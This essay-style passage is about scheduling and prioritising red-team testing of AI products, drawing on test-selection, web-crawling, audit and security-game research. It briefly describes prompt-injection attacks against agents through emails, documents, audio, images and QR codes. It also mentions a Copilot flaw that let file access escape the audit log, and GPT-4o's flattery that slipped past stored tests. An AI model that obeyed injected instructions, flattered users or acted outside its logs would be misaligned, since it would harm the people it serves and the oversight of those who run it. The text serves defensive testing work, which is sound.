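The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires larger tests less often. Financial firms that regulators select must carry out a threat-led penetration test, which simulates a real attacker's methods on live systems, at least every three years. The regulator can ask for these tests more or less often. At least once a year, all but the smallest firms must also test every system that supports a critical or important function. Central counterparties and securities depositories, which clear and settle trades, must check such systems for vulnerabilities before each deployment or redeployment. FMA's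 *DORA*, a guide from Austria's financial regulator, also lists larger changes, incidents and upgrades as reasons to test.

Rules for AI developers give more weight to changes in the model. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to update their risk reports if something, such as further training or access to new tools, undermines the earlier conclusions. They must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

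The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a full new assessment when effective computing power had risen fourfold since the last model assessed, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Effective computing power also counts more efficient training methods. A time-based rule is useful because many small updates can add up to a large change, even if none would count as significant alone.

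Three years is too long to wait between tests of an AI agent whose base model may change several times a year. But a team still needs a fixed schedule as a fallback, because product teams may fail to report a change and attackers may have invented new methods since the last test. A reasonable policy for class A would be an expert test at least once a year, and sooner after the most important changes.

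### Which stored tests to run after a change

A regression test is a test that engineers rerun after a change to see whether an old failure has returned. Large software projects have too many to run them all every time, so engineers select some, usually by following dependencies. If a developer edits a file, the system runs every test of code that uses the file, directly or through other code.

Facebook's *Predictive test selection* explains why the company, now Meta, found it wasteful to run every test that depends on changed code. Many of its products shared a few low-level libraries, so a change to its mobile code could require as many as a quarter of all tests on average. Facebook instead trained a model on past changes and test results to estimate each test's chance of failing, and ran only those most likely to fail.

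The new system ran a third of the tests that depended on the changed code. Those tests still caught more than 99.9 per cent of faulty changes before other engineers saw them, and the testing infrastructure became twice as efficient. Some tests gave different results on identical code, so Facebook retried failed tests many times when collecting training data. It also tested every change exhaustively before release, so it could still catch faults the selection had missed.

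A team with 200 AI products probably can't copy the prediction model, because the team has far fewer past changes and results to learn from. Choosing tests by their dependencies rules out few tests when the base model changes, since every test of the product depends on that model. Fixed rules are easier to apply, and the table gives a possible set.

| Change | Stored tests to run | When an expert should look |
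|---|---|---|
| New base model | All tests for the product, several times each | Always in class A; elsewhere if results shift |
| New instructions or filter | Tests of the behaviour they control, and a sample of the rest | If the change weakens a safeguard |
| New tool or data source | Tests in which the agent reads outside material or takes action, adapted to the new tool | If outsiders can put text into it, or it can act without approval |
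| New permission | Tests whose failures the team had accepted as minor | If the new action is hard to reverse |
| New user group | Tests of harmful content, including in the new users' languages | If the group includes children, patients or the public |
| New attack method | A new test, on every product that accepts the same kind of input | To write the test and examine products that fail it |

The main constraint on running these tests is usually the time experts need to review the results, rather than computing time. In the earlier example, reviewing one automated scan of the whole portfolio took about 22 expert-weeks, so four scans a year would take about 88 of the team's 120 expert-weeks. Stored tests need much less review if a program can recognise a failure with certainty, for instance by checking whether the agent sent an email to an outside address.

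### Turning findings into tests

Microsoft's RAMPART, released as open source in May 2026, applies this approach to agents. Engineers write each test in pytest, a common Python testing tool, and connect it to their agent through a small adapter. The test runs an attack or an ordinary task and checks what the agent does, including which tools it calls. Developers can run the tests automatically on every proposed change and block any change that fails.

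The product's engineers write and run the tests, so the work takes little expert time once a red team has found the flaw. RAMPART uses attacks from PyRIT, and its most mature tests cover hidden instructions in emails, documents and similar material. Engineers can also use it after an incident to reproduce what happened and then check that the fix withstands variations of the attack. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) presents such tools as part of a shift from assessing systems only before deployment to also observing and testing them afterwards.

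RAMPART can also run a test several times and set a minimum pass rate. Microsoft's example requires an action to be safe in at least 80 per cent of runs. That threshold would be far too lenient for an agent with access to private data. If the agent leaked data in one run in five, an attacker who sent it ten malicious emails would have an 89 per cent chance of at least one leak.

Running a test only a few times can let through even worse agents. With ten runs and the 80 per cent rule, an agent that fails 30 per cent of the time has a 38 per cent chance of passing. For serious harms, a team should allow no failures and use more runs, such as the 29 described earlier for a 10 per cent limit.

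When engineers write a finding as a test, the test covers only that attack and any variations they include. Microsoft describes the issue as "permanently covered" at that point, but an attacker can try something else. The same limit applies to ordinary software. *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data* (2026) notes that a test's past failures are a good guide to whether to run it again, but can't identify tests that will fail for the first time.

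Stored tests catch old failures but miss new ones, as OpenAI's tests missed GPT-4o's flattery. When a class A product gets a new base model or a powerful new tool, experts should spend some time testing it even if it passes every stored test.

### How a web crawler divides its visits

Search engines face a similar scheduling problem. Their crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, can make only a limited number of visits and can't tell whether a page has changed until they visit it again. Cho and Garcia-Molina (1999), in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, worked out how to divide those visits among pages. For a red team, the pages correspond to products and the visits to expert tests.

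They define freshness as the share of copies that match the live page. The age of a copy is zero while it matches, and otherwise the time since the page changed. If a page changes at random λ times a day on average, the chance that a copy is still current *t* days after a visit is exp(−λ*t*). With *f* evenly spaced visits a day, the average freshness *F* and average age *A* are

*F* = (*f*/λ)[1 − exp(−λ/*f*)]

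*A* = 1/(2*f*) − 1/λ + (*f*/λ²)[1 − exp(−λ/*f*)].

A crawler can sometimes gain more by visiting a page that changes less often. Suppose one page changes once a day, another changes nine times a day, and the crawler can make one visit. If it visits the slower page at midday, there is a 50 per cent chance that the page has already changed. If it has, the new copy stays current for the remaining half of the day, so the expected gain is a quarter of a day. By the same reasoning, a visit to the faster page gains only ½ × 1/18, or 1/36 of a day, because the page soon changes again.

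In Cho and Garcia-Molina's main example, five pages change one, two, three, four and five times a day respectively, and the crawler can make five visits a day in total. The table shows their two best plans and two simpler ones, with freshness and age calculated from the formulas.

| Plan | Daily visits to pages 1 to 5 | Copies current on average | Average age |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to changes | 0.33, 0.67, 1, 1.33, 1.67 | 31.7% | 9.0 hours |
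| Equal visits | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 36.5% | 6.1 hours |
| Highest freshness | 1.15, 1.36, 1.35, 1.14, 0 | 37.4% | Grows without limit |
| Lowest age | 0.84, 0.97, 1.03, 1.07, 1.09 | 36.2% | 6.0 hours |

In the plan with the highest freshness, the crawler never visits the page that changes fastest. We can check this by calculating how much freshness a page gains per extra daily visit, which is (1/λ)[1 − (1 + λ/*f*)exp(−λ/*f*)]. In the best plan, this gain must be the same for every page the crawler visits. At the printed frequencies, it is 0.216 or 0.217 for each of the first four pages. For the fifth page, it can never exceed 1/5, or 0.2, so moving a visit there would lower total freshness.

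The printed figures for the plan with the lowest age also pass a check. An extra daily visit reduces a page's average age at a rate of 1/(2*f*²) − (1/λ²)[1 − (1 + λ/*f*)exp(−λ/*f*)]. Setting this rate equal across all five pages gives 0.835 visits for the first page, compared with the printed 0.84, and matches the other four figures. Every page gets some visits under this plan, because a copy keeps aging if the crawler never refreshes it.

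Cho and Garcia-Molina also prove that visiting all pages equally often is better on both measures than visiting them in proportion to how often they change, whatever the mix of change rates. To test their assumption that pages change at random, they crawled about 720,000 pages on 270 popular sites every day for four months. Among pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes fitted the assumption well.

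AI products fit the crawling model less well than web pages do, since one base model upgrade can change dozens of products on the same day. Unlike a crawler, an organisation can also require product teams to report changes. The model is therefore most useful for spacing the routine tests that catch unreported changes. In the lowest-age plan, the number of visits varies by only about 30 per cent although change rates vary fivefold, so a team could reasonably use the same routine interval for products with similar potential for harm.

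### Products that change every day

Keeping age low is a better aim than maximizing freshness, because the longer a changed product goes untested, the more people use it and the more time attackers have to find a new flaw. A team that maximized freshness would have up-to-date results for as many products as possible, but it might stop testing a payment agent because its developers were constantly improving it. The team should also multiply each product's age by the loss at stake, because the crawling formulas treat all pages as equally important.

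Repeated expert testing achieves little for a product that changes daily. Suppose a payment agent changes about 250 times a year and the experts test it twice. By the freshness formula, the latest test covers the current version only 0.8 per cent of the time. Monthly tests lasting two weeks each would raise this to 4.8 per cent but take 24 expert-weeks, a fifth of the team's working time for the year.

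Most daily changes are minor, so the old result keeps some of its value. But someone or something has to pick out the changes that matter. An automated gate can do part of this by running stored tests on each change and blocking any that fail. The gate should also send any change on the trigger list, such as a new tool or permission, to an expert, even if the tests pass.

An organisation can also limit the changes themselves. It can group risky changes into a few releases a year, so that the experts can test them together. If a supplier offers dated versions of a model, the organisation can stay on one version until it has run the stored tests on the next. It can keep the most important restrictions in conventional software that the daily changes don't affect.

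Experts who test such a product should focus on the gate and the restrictions. If an expert confirms that a program outside the model blocks every payment above $500 without approval, the result stays valid through hundreds of changes to the agent's instructions. The test needs repeating only when somebody changes that program or gives the agent another way to pay.

### Reports from users and outside researchers

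A credible report of a failure should move a product up the queue, regardless of its testing schedule. Microsoft's security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025 and escalated more than 600 of them, about 5 per cent, to full AI safety or security cases. The share may be higher among reports about AI alone.

The company classified 28 per cent of cases as not a vulnerability and 7.4 per cent as not a safety harm, and it could not reproduce another 4.5 per cent. An expert team that stopped its other work to examine every submission would waste much of its year, so someone else should first check that each report is credible.

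*A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) extends the crawling model to use unreliable hints that a page has changed. Reports about a product can serve as similar hints for a red team, and the weight a report deserves depends on how much more likely a flawed product is to attract one than a sound product. Suppose a flawed product has a 40 per cent chance of attracting a credible report during the year, and a sound one a 5 per cent chance. After eight clean weeks of testing, a class A product in the example portfolio has a 12 per cent chance of a serious flaw. One report raises this to 52 per cent, slightly above the starting 50 per cent, so it cancels the effect of about eight weeks of clean testing.

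The same report about a class C product raises the chance of a flaw from 20 to 67 per cent. Expert testing there would still reduce expected loss by at most 1.3 units per week, compared with about 1.8 elsewhere in the portfolio, so the product team should investigate rather than the experts. But if a report shows that the product can do more damage than its class implies, for instance because it can send email, the experts should move it to the right class and test it. They should also take a product's popularity into account when weighing reports about it.

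Some reports should prompt retests of many products at once. In 2025, Microsoft received more reports of prompt injection against coding agents, and more reports of prompt injection through audio, images or QR codes. A working attack hidden in a QR code is a reason to retest every product that reads images, especially those that share the affected base model.

A lack of reports is weaker evidence, because some failures leave no trace where people normally look. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Microsoft's Copilot to open files without the access appearing in the standard audit log, so that log could not show whether anyone had used the flaw. Microsoft could check because a separate logging system had recorded the activity. It searched over 90 million log entries and found no evidence of harm to customers.

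## How product teams and attackers respond to the selection rule

Re-test triggers work only if product teams report their changes, and risk tiers work only if teams describe their products accurately. Both give teams a reason to withhold information. If a top-tier product has to wait three weeks for the experts, a team with a launch date can save three weeks by getting its product placed in a lower tier.

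People disagree about whether an organisation should let others predict what it will test. A published rule is fair because it treats similar products alike, and it lets teams prepare. But it also shows teams which answers to avoid, and may show attackers which products the experts seldom test.

### Gaming the questionnaire

A published rule can lead teams to make their products safer, as when a team avoids the top tier by removing an email agent's ability to send messages. But teams can also get a lower tier without reducing the risk. A team might write that users approve every message, although users can switch approval off. It might register the agent as two products, one that reads private mail and one that sends messages, so that neither looks dangerous alone. Or it might launch with few permissions and add the rest after the tier is assigned.

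Teams can also neglect whatever they expect nobody to test. *Randomizing regression tests using game theory* (Kukreja, Halfond and Tambe, 2013) notes that software developers often know which regression tests will run, and may submit poorly tested code for the parts those tests skip. The paper proposes drawing the tests at random, with odds chosen to make the best use of the testers' limited time.

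Factual questions, like those Microsoft uses for routing, are harder to game than questions of judgement, because it is easier to prove that a factual answer is false.

Software can check some of the answers on a form against other records. Microsoft has developed verifiable identities for agents, and policies that define which tools each agent may use. An organisation with such records could compare every form with the permissions the agent holds. These records don't show whether children use a product, so experts still need to check some forms themselves. Colleagues may also know that a form is wrong and could report it. Microsoft recently updated its whistleblower process to cover concerns about AI.

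### When understating risk stops paying

Suppose understating a product's risk saves a team *D* weeks. The organisation checks a random share *q* of forms, and a team it catches loses *F* weeks, or something the team values as much. On average, a team loses more than it gains by understating when *qF* > *D*. With a 10 per cent chance of a check and three weeks saved, *F* must exceed 3/0.1, or 30 weeks.

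The table applies this to the 150 class C products in the example portfolio, where one check takes a quarter of an expert-week.

| Share of forms checked | Expert-weeks used | Penalty needed if understating saves three weeks | Penalty needed if it saves one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.75 | 30 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 20% | 7.5 | 15 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 40% | 15 | 7.5 weeks | 2.5 weeks |

These figures assume that every check catches a false answer. If experts catch only four in five, the 30 weeks become 37.5.

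Few managers would delay a launch by 30 weeks over one wrong answer, and product teams know it. A more believable penalty is to stop a group from classifying its own products for a year. If the group releases ten products in that time and each waits three weeks for an expert to classify it, the group loses 30 weeks. The organisation can also reduce the temptation to misclassify by having experts start testing before a product is finished. If the top tier then delays the launch by only one week, the penalty can be a third as large.

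Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, analyse the choice of penalty more formally. One of their examples is a hospital that checks whether employees have looked at patients' records improperly. If *p* is the chance of an audit, *U*ₐ and *U*ᵤ are what the violator gains with and without one, and *x* is the punishment, the violator's expected gain is

*p*(*U*ₐ − *x*) + (1 − *p*)*U*ᵤ.

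Someone who gains nothing by following the rule has no reason to break it once the expected payoff from breaking it falls to zero. A product team that skips a three-week test saves three weeks if nobody checks, but must take the test anyway if somebody does, so *U*ᵤ is 3 and *U*ₐ is 0. If the probability of a check, *p*, is 0.1, the punishment must be at least 27 weeks to deter the team. Including the test, a team that is caught then loses at least 30 weeks.

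In this model, a harsher punishment also does the organisation more harm, because fear can make employees less productive. Harsher punishment could also make a product team hide an honest mistake it discovers after launch. Teams should therefore be free to correct a form without penalty until somebody selects it for a check.

### Random audits of village roads

The best evidence on whether such checks change behaviour comes from public spending. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) ran an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build government-funded roads. Villages normally had about a 4 per cent chance of a government audit. After the villages received their funding but before construction began, officials told 283 of them, in randomly chosen subdistricts, that they were certain to be audited.

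To measure theft, engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used, and surveyors collected local prices and wages. Olken compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village said it had spent. In ordinary villages 27.7 per cent of the money was missing, compared with 19.2 per cent in villages that expected an audit. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058), but was significant when Olken included related works such as culverts.

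The threat of an audit seems to have caused the improvement. Auditors visited some villages both during and after construction, and the rest only after, but Olken found no significant difference between the two groups.

Even when an audit was certain, almost a fifth of the money went missing, probably because the penalties were weak. Auditors reported problems in 90 per cent of villages, but most of the problems were procedural, such as missing receipts, and prosecutions were rare. The audits had more effect where the village head would face an election within two years. Olken's estimates suggest that only about 6 per cent went missing in those villages.

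Some officials may also have turned to a benefit the auditors didn't examine. Relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in villages expecting an audit than in other villages. Olken considers this suggestive evidence that one kind of corruption replaced another. Similarly, if an AI team always checks permissions but never asks who uses a product, its forms might become more accurate about permissions and less accurate about users.

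Central checks can also weaken other kinds of scrutiny. Olken invited hundreds of villagers to meetings about the spending and found little average effect on the missing money. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) built on that experiment and found that encouraging villagers to take part had a large effect where no audit was planned, but no effect where an audit was planned. Product teams might similarly test less if they expect the experts to do it, so the experts should ask for a team's own results before they start testing.

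### Brazil's audit lottery

In 2003, Brazil's federal comptroller began using a public lottery to choose municipalities to audit, and by February 2015 it had audited 1,949. A mayor's chance of being audited during one term ranged from 8.6 to 26.4 per cent across states, so the 10 per cent in the questionnaire example is realistic.

*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) compares municipalities facing a repeat audit with those facing their first. A lottery had chosen both groups, and auditors measured corruption in the same way in each. Municipalities with an earlier audit had about 8 per cent fewer acts of corruption. This probably understates the effect, because news of audits also influenced other mayors. Each additional audit of a neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5 per cent in municipalities with an AM radio station. There was no sign of such an effect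 in municipalities without local media.

An earlier audit also made later legal action, such as a police operation or a mayor's conviction, 20 per cent more likely. Avis and colleagues estimate that fear of legal costs explains 72 per cent of the fall in corruption. The 72 per cent figure depends on their model of how mayors behave, whereas the 8 per cent comes directly from the lottery.

In an experiment by Zamboni and Litschig, the comptroller told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them, chosen at random, in a year's time. The announcement raised the risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points and cut the share of local purchases involving waste or corruption by about a fifth.

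Mayors who file accounts and product teams that fill in questionnaires both report on themselves to a distant office that can check only a few reports. But a mayor who lies risks prison or a ban from office, while a product team risks a delay. The team also has less to gain from lying, and its employer already holds many of the records needed to check its answers. The field results are good evidence that random checks can change behaviour, but because of these differences, the percentages may not apply to questionnaires.

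The earlier audits in Brazil had no detectable effect on mismanagement, such as badly completed documents. Random checks may likewise discourage deliberate understatement but may not help employees who misread a question. Several employees did this when classifying systems under the EU AI Act, and they need clearer questions. The effect of local radio suggests that an organisation should tell all its product teams what its checks have found.

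### Attackers who know the odds

Attackers can also respond to the selection rule, by choosing products that experts seldom test. Researchers model this with security games, in which a defender who can't protect everything commits to a random schedule. The attacker then picks the best target, knowing the odds but not the outcome of each draw. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, meaning that one side commits first and the other responds.

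Suppose a defender can guard one of two products each day. A successful attack would gain the attacker 100 units from a payment agent or 20 from a chatbot, at the defender's expense, and an attack on the guarded product gains nothing. If the defender guards the agent with probability *p*, attacking the agent gains 100(1 − *p*) on average and attacking the chatbot gains 20*p*. The defender does best by making these equal:

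100(1 − *p*) = 20*p*, so *p* = 5/6.

The attacker then expects 16.7 units from either product. If the defender always guarded the agent, the attacker would take 20 units from the chatbot. If the defender tossed a coin each day, the attacker would choose the agent and expect 50 units. *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources* (2017) warns that attackers can exploit simple randomization like this.

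Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used randomized schedules for vehicle checkpoints since August 2007 and for dog patrols since November 2007. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes the software, ARMOR, which accounts for several types of attacker, from petty criminals to terrorists, and gives important targets more protection. Officers can override its schedules.

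Previously, the police had set up one checkpoint a day in a fixed, repeating sequence, so anyone who watched long enough could predict the next location. Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, calculated that three dog teams following ARMOR's schedule would protect the airport better than six assigned at random with equal odds. That result assumes attackers behave as the model predicts. But in laboratory games, ARMOR's schedules also did better than equal-odds assignment against human players, including those who couldn't observe the defence.

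The evidence from the airport is weaker. Seven vehicle stops in January 2009 found firearms, but Taylor and colleagues call this encouraging rather than conclusive. The police were also running more checkpoints because their budget had grown, and nobody can count the attacks that the schedule discouraged.

Television and newspapers covered ARMOR widely. Taylor and colleagues argue that this publicity doesn't make it less effective, because the schedule is designed for attackers who already know the odds. Blocki and colleagues likewise think audits should work even when everyone knows the method. An organisation can therefore publish its tiering questions and the chance of a check, and keep secret only which forms it has drawn.

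### Why a red team is not a patrol

Unlike a patrol, which protects a place only while it is there, a red team finds flaws for others to repair, and those repairs keep protecting the product after the team leaves. If an attacker learns that the team spent March on the payment agent, that does not make April a good time to attack it.

Because repairs last, a team can defend against a well-informed attacker without a random schedule. Under the best plan for the example portfolio, a class A product has an expected loss of about 7.1 units after testing, a class B product about 3.6 and a class C product 0.4. An attacker who could choose only one product, and who gained whatever the organisation lost, would choose one from class A. The team would minimise that attacker's gain by giving each class A product 9.7 weeks of testing and each class B product 0.6, which leaves an expected loss of about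 4.5 units in each. This plan removes about 516 units of expected loss across the portfolio, compared with 527 under the best plan. Varying the weeks at random would make the defence weaker, because a product loses more protection from a missed week than it gains from an extra one.

The best plan stays the same even if attackers can target every product at once, as automated tools may allow, because it is already based on the assumption that someone exploits every missed flaw.

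A product placed in the wrong class is a far better target than any of these. A class C product with class A's risk still carries its full 50 units of risk, about seven times as much as a tested class A product. An attacker can notice, without seeing the form, that a product described as a drafting aid can send email. This is another reason to check class C products at random, and to keep the list of untested products confidential even if the selection rule is public.

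Live monitoring is more like a patrol because it can stop an attack in progress. Amii's *Game Theoretic Malware Detection* applies a security game to app stores and email services, which can't run every detection tool on every file and face attackers who look for the gaps. An organisation that can't run all of its agents' filters on every message could choose at random which ones to run, with a higher chance of running each filter on messages that could do more harm.

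Random timing is also useful for retesting. If experts always test a payment agent in March, its developers can tidy it up in February and postpone a risky change until April. Avis and colleagues recount that in Puerto Rico, audit reports published just before elections reduced corruption in the short term, but the effect later faded. They contrast this with Brazil, where mayors can't anticipate the audits. An expert team could randomly choose the date of each class A product's yearly test. The choice has to allow for who is free and qualified. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) notes that an auditor may lack the expertise to inspect some targets.
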